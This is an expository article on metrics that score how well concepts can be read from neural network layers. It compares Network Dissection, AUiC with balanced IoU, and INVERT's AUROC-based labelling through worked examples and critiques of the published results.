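# Scoring how well concepts can be read from each layer of a neural network

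## What it means to read a concept out of a layer

A deep neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the new list, its activations, to the next layer. Training adjusts how the layers do this, but no one decides beforehand what each number should stand for. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned therefore compare its activations with properties that people can name, called concepts, such as "wheel", "wood" or "red". Over the past decade, researchers have built several metrics that score how well concepts can be read from a layer. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) proposed one of them, the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, while working on networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on.

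Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, splits any reading of this kind into two parts, the inputs that a researcher shows the model and the arithmetic that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. Both are choices, so using different pictures or a different rule for summarising activations can change the score even when the network stays the same.

### Channels, activation maps and directions

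In a network that processes images, a convolutional layer divides the image into a coarse grid and outputs one number per channel at each grid location. A channel's values across the whole grid form its activation map, which shows roughly where in the image the channel responds. (Some papers call a channel a "unit" or "neuron".) The layers that Losch and colleagues worked with had between 512 and 4,096 channels. A language model has a sequence of words or word pieces instead of a grid, and a neuron has one activation at each position.

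Take a photo of a bicycle parked under a round lamp, and a layer whose grid has only six locations. The wheels fall in the bottom left and bottom right, the lamp in the top middle. Two of the layer's channels might look like this:

| Location | Wheel there? | Channel A | Channel B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| top middle (lamp) | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| top right | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
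| bottom left | yes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| bottom middle | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| bottom right | yes | 0 | 6 | 6 |

We can use a channel as a detector by choosing an activation threshold θ and counting the channel as "on" wherever its value exceeds θ. At θ = 2, channel A is on at one wheel but not the other, and channel B is on at the other wheel and the lamp, so neither is a good wheel detector. Their sum is a good wheel detector because, at θ = 5, it is on at both wheels and nowhere else.

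That sum is an example of a direction, a weighted combination of a layer's channels (here both weights are 1). It is called a direction because, if each channel is an axis, the layer's output at one location is a point in space, and the weighted combination measures how far that point lies along a line through the space. A single channel is the special case where the line is one of the axes. "This layer has a wheel channel" is therefore a much stronger claim than "wheels can be found in this layer", and much of the disagreement between metrics comes from which of these two claims they test. Losch and colleagues use the word inspectability for the stronger one.

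### Overlap, ranking and probes

Checking a channel against a concept requires concept annotations. Some mark the exact pixels the concept covers, while others record only whether an image or text contains it.

With pixel annotations the usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. Write M for the set of locations where the channel is on and L for the set that annotators labelled with the concept. Then

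IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

the shared area divided by the area that either covers. In the bicycle photo at θ = 2, channel A shares one location with the wheels out of two covered in total, so its IoU is 1/2. Channel B scores 1/3 because of the lamp. Raise θ to 5 and the lamp drops out, which lifts B to 1/2 as well. The direction A + B reaches 1. An IoU therefore always depends on somebody's choice of θ. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this score into a way of labelling channels: they scale each activation map up to the size of the annotation, add up the intersections and unions over a whole dataset, and divide once at the end.

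When only whole-image labels exist, a common alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of positive examples that a detector catches against the share of negative examples that it wrongly flags, as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a channel's average activation is 4.1 and 2.0 on two photos with a bicycle, and 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5 on three photos without one. The bicycle photo has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

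Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, match neurons to concepts this way, and count it as an advantage that they need no pixel masks. But a whole-image label doesn't show where the concept appears in the image. A channel that responds to roads could score well for "bicycle" because bicycles and roads tend to appear in the same photos, whereas IoU would give it a lower score for activating in the wrong place.

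A probe goes further than either score by learning to predict the concept from a layer's activations. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains while keeping the network fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the linear version, which in effect searches for the best direction and threshold. More flexible probes can combine channels in more complicated ways. With any probe, some of the accuracy may come from the probe's own learning rather than from how the layer represents the concept. Voita and Titov (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that a probe can be about as accurate on random tags attached to word types as on genuine linguistic labels.

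### Broden

Studies of single channels most often use Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, for annotations. Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing image collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. They merged synonyms so that every class corresponds to one English word, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. They also added their own colour labels, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

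| Kind of concept | Average images per class | Number of classes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| scenes | 38 | 468 | ADE only |
| parts of objects | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| textures | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| materials | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| colours | 59,250 | 11 | computed for every pixel |

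These classes add up to 1,376, although Bau and colleagues describe testing each channel on 1,197 segmentation tasks. Losch and colleagues skip scenes and evaluate 729 Broden concepts, which equals 1,197 minus the 468 scenes.

In Broden, scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most other labels are assigned pixel by pixel. One pixel can carry several labels. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", so a channel that responds there could reasonably be given any of the three names, and a method that assigns one name per channel has to choose among them. A channel that tracks something sensible that Broden has no label for will score badly on any measure based on the dataset, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge.

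### The number that was missing

In 2017, Network Dissection scored each layer by counting the distinct concepts for which it had a matching channel. Losch and colleagues still thought inspectability lacked a unifying metric, and gave this as one reason deep networks are hard to inspect. The other was that networks spread their representations over hundreds of channels, much as the two wheels above were spread over A and B.

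They faced both problems in their own project. They were inserting semantic bottlenecks into trained networks and needed to compare the layers before and after. Semantic bottlenecks are narrow layers meant to make each channel stand for one concept. Some of the new layers had channels that could take any value, while others had channels that were only ever 0 or 1. To compare the layers fairly, they needed a metric that met three requirements.

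The score had to be a single number from 0, when no channel aligns with any concept, to 1, when the overlap is perfect. Network Dissection accepts a channel as a detector once its IoU with a concept exceeds 0.04, so even a layer where every channel passes could score far below 1.

The method also had to allow comparison across activation functions, the formulas applied to a layer's raw output. Network Dissection sets the threshold θ so that each channel counts as on for the top 0.5% of its values. If a channel outputs only 0 and 1, this rule can set θ to 1. No value then exceeds θ, so the channel seems never to respond.

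The metric also had to avoid favouring large concepts over small ones, as plain IoU does. Noise at the edges lowers the IoU of a small concept, such as an eye, much more than that of a large one, such as a wall. Suppose a concept covers two pixels, and a channel finds one of them plus one wrong neighbour. Its IoU is 1/3. If the concept covers a hundred pixels and the channel again misses one and adds one, the IoU is 99/101, or 0.98.

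AUiC matches each channel to its best concept, using a version of IoU that corrects for size, then averages the share of channels that pass at each of a range of thresholds. It has not become a common standard. Wilam, writing in November 2026, still finds that neuron-level readings use thresholds without a unit, and argues that a reading counts as a measurement only if it is reported with the population of inputs it covers, its unit, evidence that the numbers come from the model, and the smallest change it can detect between training checkpoints.

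### Areas under different curves

Many papers in this field report an "area under the curve", but the term refers to quite different quantities. "Area under the concept curve" is not an established name for any of them. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what varies along the horizontal axis.

AUiC is the area under a curve whose horizontal axis is the overlap threshold, ξ, the score a channel must reach to count as a detector of its concept. The curve's height at each threshold is the fraction of the layer's channels that reach it, so the area describes the whole layer.

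AUROC is calculated by varying the classifier's own threshold, though the axis shows the false positive rate that each threshold produces. It describes one detector and one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), for instance, uses it to compare probes. The AUROC and AUiC scales are easy to confuse. An AUROC of 0.2 is worse than guessing, but an AUiC of 0.2 on Broden was a big improvement for Losch and colleagues, whose unmodified networks scored under 0.05.

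A third family of scores varies the amount of data used to train the probe. Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, using a probe retrained as more labels arrive. The message is short when the probe learns from few examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that this length is the area under a curve of probe loss against dataset size, so here a smaller area is better. They also show that the ranking of two representations can flip as the dataset grows, so they propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a target level, such as the lowest loss any predictor could reach. That lowest loss is often unknown, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) replaces it with the test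 loss that the trained model achieved.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) instead varies the capacity of the probe, for example the maximum depth of a decision tree. Its score, called explicitness, is 1 minus the rescaled area between the curve of loss against capacity and the curve's lowest point. A score of 1 means that the simplest probe does as well as any larger one.

The axis can also be network depth. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trains a probe at every layer and reports the mean accuracy over all layers, which amounts to the area under the accuracy curve divided by the number of layers. It also reports the depth at which accuracy peaks and a centre of mass, which is the average layer index weighted by accuracy. An average over depth describes the network as a whole, so it can't be used to identify the most readable layer.

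### Present, easy to read, or used

These areas are constructed differently and relate to different questions about a layer: whether it contains a concept, whether the concept is easy to read there, and whether the network uses it.

Presence is the weakest of these. Its natural measure in information theory is mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if no one can decrypt it. They also note that processing cannot add information about a label, so by this measure the raw pixels are always at least as good as the best layer. A concept score that rises with depth must therefore be measuring something other than presence.

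Scores usually measure how easily a concept can be read from a layer, which depends on the method used to read it. Eastwood and colleagues compare three ways of encoding the same facts. A noisy copy is simple to read, but the noise limits how accurate any method can be. Raw images can be read with a powerful probe but not a linear one. A linear mixture, in which every channel holds a little of every fact, lets a linear probe recover everything perfectly, yet it gets the worst possible score on a measure of whether each channel holds a single fact. AUiC is similarly strict because it uses only one channel and one threshold, so a layer with a low AUiC may still contain many concepts that can be read from directions across channels. High probe accuracy can also mislead, because a direction can separate the labelled examples well and still align poorly with the concept. For this reason, *Probing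 the Probes* (2025) advises against choosing a layer by accuracy alone.

Finding out whether the network uses a concept requires an intervention. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) copy activations from a model's run on one bar chart into its run on an altered chart, and measure how far the model's preference shifts back towards the original answer. They plot this effect against depth. The resulting curve can look much like a curve of probe accuracy, but it measures the activations' effect on the answer, not how well a concept can be read from them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in two small language models, the internal features that produce a probe's score are mostly not the ones that drive the text the model writes.

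## Matching one channel to one concept

Network Dissection and AUiC both start by assigning each channel a single concept. They threshold the channel's activation maps at θ, compare the resulting masks with the annotations for every concept, and pick the concept that overlaps best. The two methods choose θ and measure overlap differently, and either difference can change which concept a channel is assigned.

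### Network Dissection: one fixed threshold per channel

Bau and colleagues use the same θ for a channel with every concept, set so that the channel is on for the top 0.5% of its values. They enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the neighbouring values.

Network Dissection then computes the IoU over the dataset, but for each concept it skips images that have no labels of that concept's kind, such as material. Broden's material labels all come from one of its five source collections, so a photo from another collection may contain a lot of unlabeled wood. Without this rule, responding to that wood would lower a good wood channel's IoU. A channel that passes the 0.04 cut-off for several concepts is matched to the one with the highest IoU, and several channels can match the same concept.

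*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best example channels in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3. The cut-off is low in absolute terms, since a mask and a concept that cover equally many pixels need to share only about 8% of their area to pass. But it is well above chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank.

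A channel with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a channel in a scene classifier whose IoU with "airplane" is only 0.09. Using only its peak activation, they could tell airplane photos from other photos in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They also loosened the quantile from 0.5% to 1% while keeping the 0.04 cut-off, so the quantile is a convention.

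The choice of quantile limits the size of concept a channel can match. The IoU of two masks can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. A mask covering 0.5% of the pixels therefore can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, or less than 0.02%, unless the channel fires unusually often in the images that count for that concept. Loosening the quantile shifts this range towards larger concepts.

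Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied the quantile between 0.25% and 4% and found that looser settings gave more channels general labels such as colours and textures. For example, a channel that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses were both labelled "brown". They chose 0.5% because it brought out the more specific concepts, while an even tighter setting missed some objects.

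### AUiC: a separate threshold for every pair

AUiC instead looks for the best θ for each pair of channel and concept. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) had already chosen a threshold per pair while studying networks that generate images. It used a separate validation set to pick the θ that made the mask most informative about the concept, measured as their mutual information divided by their joint entropy. It then computed the IoU.

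Losch and colleagues maximise the overlap score itself. Their score is balanced IoU, which they write as mIoU. If M is the mask, L is the annotation, and M̄ and L̄ are the pixels outside each, then

balanced IoU = ½ × ( |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L| + |M̄ ∩ L̄| / |M̄ ∪ L̄| ).

As in Network Dissection, each of the four areas is a sum over the whole dataset. The first fraction is ordinary IoU, and the second is the IoU of the two backgrounds.

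Suppose the whole dataset has 10,000 pixels and the concept covers 100 of them. At some θ the channel fires on 150 pixels, 80 of which belong to the concept. Together the mask and the concept cover 170 pixels, so the IoU is 80/170, or 0.471. That leaves 9,830 pixels outside both, out of 9,920 that are outside at least one, so the complement IoU is 0.991. The balanced IoU is the average, 0.731. Here is how the scores might change as θ falls:

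| Threshold θ | Pixels on | Of these, in the concept | IoU | Complement IoU | Balanced IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above every activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| strict | 50 | 45 | 0.429 | 0.994 | 0.711 |
| medium | 150 | 80 | 0.471 | 0.991 | 0.731 |
| loose | 400 | 95 | 0.235 | 0.969 | 0.602 |
| below every activation | 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |

Network Dissection would use the strict mask, since 50 pixels is 0.5% of 10,000. AUiC would use the medium mask of these five. AUiC would then repeat the search for every other concept and assign the channel the concept with the highest balanced IoU.

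The first row shows why AUiC counts only from 0.5 up. An empty mask finds none of the concept, but it scores 0.495 because it gets nearly all of the background right. For a rarer concept it would score closer to 0.5 but never reach it. A mask that fires at random can't beat 0.5 either, except by chance in a finite dataset. If the mask and the concept are statistically independent, the two fractions never add up to more than 1, however large the mask or the concept is.

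Losch and colleagues rejected the fixed quantile mainly because of their unsupervised bottlenecks, whose outputs are one-hot, meaning that at each location one channel outputs 1 and the rest output 0. For such channels, the quantile rule can set θ to 1, which leaves the mask empty. AUiC's search easily finds a suitable θ because any value between 0 and 1 gives the correct mask. In one of these layers, Network Dissection with default settings assigned concepts to only 4 of the 25 channels, while AUiC's search assigned concepts to 20.

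This failure depends on the comparison being strict. Bau and colleagues wrote their rule with "greater than or equal to", so a channel with θ = 1 would still count as on wherever its enlarged map equals exactly 1. Interpolation would trim the edges of each region, but the mask wouldn't usually be empty. Some of the gap between 4 and 20 may therefore come from how the software handles ties, though a quantile is still an awkward way to threshold a channel with only two values. It is also unclear what a channel needed to count among the 20, since the search always returns a best concept.

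The search also helped with ordinary continuous channels. Losch and colleagues compared AUiC's search with Network Dissection on four channels from a supervised bottleneck, in which each channel had been trained on a known concept. They used 100 street scenes with 40 labelled concepts. Three of the trained concepts (eye, ear and back) were not among the 40. For those channels, the search chose the sensible substitutes "head", "head" and "torso", while Network Dissection chose "leg", "torso" and "leg". The fourth channel had been trained on "arm", which was among the 40, but the search labelled it "torso" and Network Dissection "leg".

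### Checking the comparison of IoU and balanced IoU

Losch and colleagues took four channels from another supervised bottleneck and listed the two best concepts under each measure, to show that balanced IoU removes the bias towards large concepts. The last column below, which is not in their table, gives the lowest plain IoU that the top concept under balanced IoU could have had.

| Trained concept | Best by IoU | Best by balanced IoU | Implied minimum IoU |
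|---|---|---|---|
| hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) | 0.14 |
| lamp shade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) | 0.16 |
| foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) | 0.06 |
| wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) | 0.06 |

Balanced IoU clearly gives more sensible names. Losch and colleagues describe its assignments as consistent with the trained concepts, which is a little generous because AUiC keeps only the top concept. The hair channel would therefore become "person", and the foot channel's top concepts are tied at two decimals, with "person" listed first. Still, hair and feet belong to people, whereas "painted" has little to do with lamp shades.

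The two columns are inconsistent if they used the same masks and the same averaging. The complement IoU can't exceed 1, so a balanced IoU of b requires a plain IoU of at least 2b − 1. For "shade" that minimum is 0.16, or 0.15 if 0.58 was rounded up. But the winner in the IoU column for the same channel scored only 0.07, so "shade" should have won there too. The hair row has the same problem, since the minimum is 0.14 for "person" and 0.10 for "hair", both above the 0.07 for "torso". The foot and wood rows could be consistent.

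A search for the θ that maximises plain IoU would also have given at least 0.15 for "shade", so the IoU column must use different thresholds, a different way of averaging, or both. It may use Network Dissection's fixed quantile, or it may average IoU image by image, as Losch and colleagues seem to have in mind when they argue that a noisy small annotation pulls down the average over samples. The paper doesn't specify. Either way, more than the overlap measure changed between the columns, and the better labels may be due as much to the threshold search as to balanced IoU.

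The published method omits several other details. It compares the activation map with the annotation directly but doesn't specify how to bring them to the same size, or which values of θ to try. It also sums over all images, including those without the concept. Network Dissection drops images that lack the relevant kind of label, but the published method doesn't specify whether to do so. On Broden, keeping those images could noticeably lower the scores of materials and parts.

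### How much of the size bias goes away

Balanced IoU does correct for chance overlap with large concepts. If a concept covers 30% of all pixels and a mask of the same size is placed at random, their expected IoU is 0.18, which is higher than a fairly good match with a small concept would score. Under balanced IoU, this accidental match scores only about 0.36, well below the level at which AUiC starts counting. The correction matters a great deal when a method searches over θ, because a loose threshold lets almost any channel overlap with a concept like "brown".

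The balanced score doesn't fix the problem that Losch and colleagues use to motivate it, that noise affects small annotations more. In the earlier example, one missed pixel and one wrong one gave a two-pixel concept an IoU of 1/3 and a hundred-pixel concept 0.98. In a dataset of 10,000 pixels, the balanced scores are 0.67 and 0.99. The gap is half as large, but so is the usable scale, because AUiC ignores everything below 0.5. When AUiC rescales the range from 0.5 to 1 to run from 0 to 1, the two scores become 0.33 and 0.98 again.

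When a concept is small, nearly all of the dataset is background. Unless the channel fires far too often, the complement IoU therefore stays close to 1, and balanced IoU is close to ½ + IoU/2, which is plain IoU on a different scale. For instance, the 0.53 for "wood" in the table above could mean a plain IoU of as little as 0.06, not far above Network Dissection's cut-off.

Balanced IoU also tends to label a dead channel, one whose output never changes, with the rarest concept in the dataset. Such a channel can only produce an empty mask or a full one. If a concept covers a share p of the pixels, the empty mask scores (1 − p)/2 and the full mask scores p/2, so the best available score is max(p, 1 − p)/2. This is highest for the rarest concept unless another concept covers almost all the pixels.

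In one of the 50-channel bottlenecks that Losch and colleagues trained, only 18 channels were ever active during validation, and the other 32 were dead. Dead channels don't inflate the layer's score, because each one scores below 0.5 and adds nothing to AUiC. But anyone who reads the labels without the scores could conclude that the layer has dozens of detectors for some obscure object.

Live channels that match concepts only weakly also tend to be matched to small ones. The search can always choose an empty mask, which scores 0.4995 for a concept covering 0.1% of the pixels but 0.4 for one covering 20%. The larger concept therefore needs substantial overlap with the channel to equal the smaller one's score. Some of this penalty is justified, because large concepts overlap with more things by chance, but the score is still biased by size.

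### Choosing and scoring on the same images

AUiC picks the θ and concept that score highest on a set of images and then reports that same score, so some of their margin over the alternatives will be due to chance. A channel that happens to fire on a few pixels of a rare object in one dataset may not do so in another.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how large the error can be. They treat labelling a channel as machine learning in reverse. In ordinary training, a fixed label guides the search for a matching network, while here a fixed channel guides the search for a matching label. Both searches can overfit. If there are |C| candidate concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured IoU lies within

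√( log(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where n is the number of examples that the channel or the concept marks. The chosen concept is then worse than the truly best one by at most twice this margin.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043 for one concept fixed in advance. It rises to 0.072 for the best of 729 concepts, the number AUiC uses from Broden. Trying 100 thresholds for each concept is roughly like having 100 times as many candidates, which raises the margin to 0.086. Extra candidates widen the margin only modestly because their number enters through a logarithm, so having enough examples matters more.

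These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. However, the formula assumes independent examples, and neighbouring pixels in a photo are strongly correlated, so the effective n may be closer to the number of images than to the number of pixels. The street-scene dataset that Losch and colleagues annotated for AUiC has 100 images, and three of its 40 concepts appear in ten images or fewer. With 100 independent examples and 40 candidates, the margin is 0.19.

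A simple remedy would be to choose θ and the concept on one half of the images and compute the score on the other half. The GAN study did this for θ, but Losch and colleagues don't describe a split. It's hard to guess how much one would change their results. The scores of strong matches should barely change, but channels just above 0.5 could easily fall below it.

Yan and colleagues also test whether a label is stable without collecting more data. They resample the images with replacement, repeat the matching, and count how often each concept is the best match. They ran this 100 times on channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which labels channels using a model trained on images and text instead of using annotated masks. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from knowing where the concept is in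 the image.

### INVERT: ranking images instead of overlapping masks

Inverse Recognition (INVERT), by Bykov and colleagues, does not use θ. It averages each activation map into one number per image and assigns the channel the concept with the highest AUROC. Because this requires only whole-image labels, the method works with ordinary classification datasets, and it can also label neurons that have no activation map.

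INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It starts with the best single concepts, adds another concept to each, keeps the best few results, and repeats until the combinations reach a chosen length. The same search over masks takes much longer.

INVERT's formula counts a pair of images only if the one with the concept has a strictly higher activation, so ties count as failures. This makes little difference for continuous activations, but it would matter for neurons with only two values. Suppose a neuron is on for 80% of images with the concept and 10% of those without. This formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the usual convention of counting ties as half gives 0.85. A dead neuron scores 0 for every concept instead of 0.5.

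Bykov and colleagues first tested INVERT on output neurons, where the correct label is known. On three image classifiers, it recovered between 73% and 87% of the labels, against about 19% for Network Dissection. The comparison is not very fair to Network Dissection, because a classifier's output is a single number with no map to compare with a mask, and the masks came from bounding boxes. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, INVERT scored 98.8% against Network Dissection's 95.1% on one, and the two methods tied at 95.2% on the other. INVERT's results there are still impressive because it used no location information.

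Hidden channels have no correct labels to check against, so Bykov and colleagues compared the scores of each method's labels for these channels. They used two networks trained to recognise scenes and took concepts from the ADE part of Broden. The table gives averages over all channels in a layer, with one concept per channel.

| Layer | IoU of INVERT's label | IoU of Network Dissection's label | AUROC of INVERT's label | AUROC of Network Dissection's label |
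|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, layer 3 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| ResNet18, layer 4 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DenseNet161, block 4 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| DenseNet161, final features | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Each method's labels do best on the score it maximises but badly on the other. In ResNet18's layer 3, the concept with the best IoU has an AUROC barely above chance, while the concept with the best AUROC has almost no overlap with the channel's peaks. Across concepts with nonzero IoU, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.21 to 0.34.

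Bykov and colleagues take this as evidence against IoU. In one of their examples, IoU labels a layer 3 channel "car" and AUROC labels it "ocean". "Ocean" has an IoU of 0, yet ocean scenes are among the images with the highest average activation. But the average IoU in that layer is 0.012, so Network Dissection would have left nearly all of its channels unlabelled. The two methods also measure different things. Moderate activation across a whole scene raises the average over the map, whereas Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of values. In layer 4, where there are more real matches by IoU, the IoU labels also have a respectable AUROC of 0.84.

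INVERT has its own bias towards rare concepts. The highest AUROC usually belongs to one narrow class, because a small, uniform group of images is easier to rank near the top than a broad one. Bykov and colleagues counter this by requiring a label to cover a minimum share of the dataset. One channel in ResNet18 scored 0.96 for "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of images. When they required at least 1%, the best label was a combination of public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUROC of 0.82.

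Rare concepts also make AUROC harder to estimate. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, AUROC converged faster than IoU for a concept of ordinary frequency, but much more slowly for one that appeared in 0.1% of examples. Each class in the ImageNet validation set, which Bykov and colleagues often use, has that frequency (50 of 50,000 images). The worst-case margin for one such class is 0.19, whereas it would be 0.012 for a concept present in half the images.

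AUROC has the advantage of a standard significance test. It is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which is used to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Bykov and colleagues can therefore attach a p-value to each label. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

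The test is valid only if the researcher chose the concept before looking at the data, but INVERT reports the best-scoring of many concepts. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the 473 broader categories that Bykov and colleagues add, a neuron unrelated to any of them would still pass at the 0.05 level for about 74 concepts by chance. A simple correction would be to require a p-value below 0.05 divided by 1,473, or about 0.00003.

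A significant label can also be wrong if the dataset lacks the right concept. INVERT labelled one ResNet18 neuron "African chameleon", and the label passed the significance test. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99.

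## From matched channels to one score for the layer

Once every channel has a concept and an overlap score, a layer with K channels has K labelled scores. Combining them into a single number requires deciding whether to count channels or concepts, and whether to add the scores or average them. These decisions can reverse the ranking of two layers even when the matches stay the same.

### Counting distinct concepts

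In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts among a layer's channels that pass the 0.04 cut-off. They call this count the number of unique detectors. A layer with ten dog channels and one tree channel has eleven detectors, but only two unique ones.

The count only reflects whether a match passes the threshold, not how good it is. A channel with an IoU of 0.5 counts the same as one with 0.05, and a channel with 0.039 isn't counted. The count also depends on the width of the layer, since K channels can't detect more than K concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier. They removed the layers after the last convolutional one, widened that layer from 256 to 768 channels, and trained the network to recognise scenes. Its accuracy was 0.5% lower than the standard version's, but the wider layer had many more detectors in total and many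 more unique detectors.

Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 channels added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. The extra channels might also respond to things that Broden has no label for, which the count would miss.

### The area under the AUiC curve is an average

AUiC replaces the single cut-off with a range of overlap thresholds. Write bₖ for the balanced IoU of channel k with its best concept. The curve's height at a threshold ξ is the fraction of channels with bₖ ≥ ξ. Losch and colleagues take the area under this curve from ξ = 0.5 to 1 and double it, so that the highest possible score is 1:

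AUiC = (2/K) ∫ N(ξ) dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1,

where N(ξ) is the number of channels with bₖ ≥ ξ.

The curve is a descending staircase that drops by 1/K each time ξ passes a channel's score. Take a layer with five channels whose scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5:

| Range of ξ | Channels that pass | Height of the curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
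| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total area is 0.14, so AUiC is 0.28. The two channels at 0.5 pass only at the first point of the range, so they add no area.

There is a shorter way to get the same number. A channel with score bₖ passes at every threshold from 0.5 up to bₖ and at none above it. It therefore adds a strip of height 1/K and length bₖ − 0.5 to the area, or nothing if its score is below 0.5. Adding up the strips gives

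AUiC = (2/K) Σ max(0, bₖ − 0.5).

For the five channels, this is 2/5 × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.28 again. AUiC is therefore the average of the channels' balanced IoUs, each rescaled so that 0.5 or less becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. For the same reason, the area under a survival curve equals the average lifespan.

Losch and colleagues integrate over ξ so that the result doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. But the integral adds no information beyond the average, and it discards the distribution of scores that the full curve shows. Suppose two layers have 100 channels each. In the first, ten channels are perfect detectors and the rest match nothing. In the second, every channel scores 0.55. Both layers have an AUiC of 0.1, but anyone looking for usable detectors would want the first, and plotting the curves would show the difference.

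The formula still depends on some choices. The lower limit of 0.5 is a gradual cut-off, because a channel just above it adds almost nothing to the score. Every threshold has equal weight, so improving a channel from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score as much as improving one from 0.9 to 1, even though only the second change produces a perfect detector.

Averaging also makes AUiC easier to interpret. For small concepts, balanced IoU is close to ½ + IoU/2, so the rescaled score 2(bₖ − 0.5) is roughly the plain IoU. An AUiC of 0.2 on small concepts therefore means that the channels have an average IoU of about 0.2 with their best concepts, not that 20% of the channels are detectors.

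### What happens when layers differ in width

AUiC differs from Network Dissection's count in its threshold and in measuring channels instead of distinct concepts. Losch and colleagues give the second difference less attention, but it matters more when layers have different widths.

Deleting the two channels at 0.5 from the five-channel example raises the layer's AUiC from 0.28 to 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47, even though the layer can detect exactly what it could before. Adding a detector can lower the score. If a sixth channel matches a new concept with a balanced IoU of 0.6, AUiC falls from 0.28 to 0.27, because the new channel's rescaled score of 0.2 is below the existing average.

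Channels that match the same concept each count in full toward AUiC. A layer with 20 road channels, each scoring 0.9, has an AUiC of 0.8, and so does a layer with 20 channels that score 0.9 on 20 different concepts. Network Dissection would count one unique detector in the first layer and 20 in the second.

These properties affect the comparisons that Losch and colleagues designed the metric to make. One of their two street-scene networks, PSPNet, has a late layer with 4,096 channels, which they compare with a bottleneck of 20. If the original layer contained perfect detectors for 20 different concepts and its other 4,076 channels matched nothing, its AUiC would be 20/4,096, or about 0.005. A bottleneck that copied the 20 detectors would score 1, roughly 200 times as high, only because it left out the channels that matched nothing.

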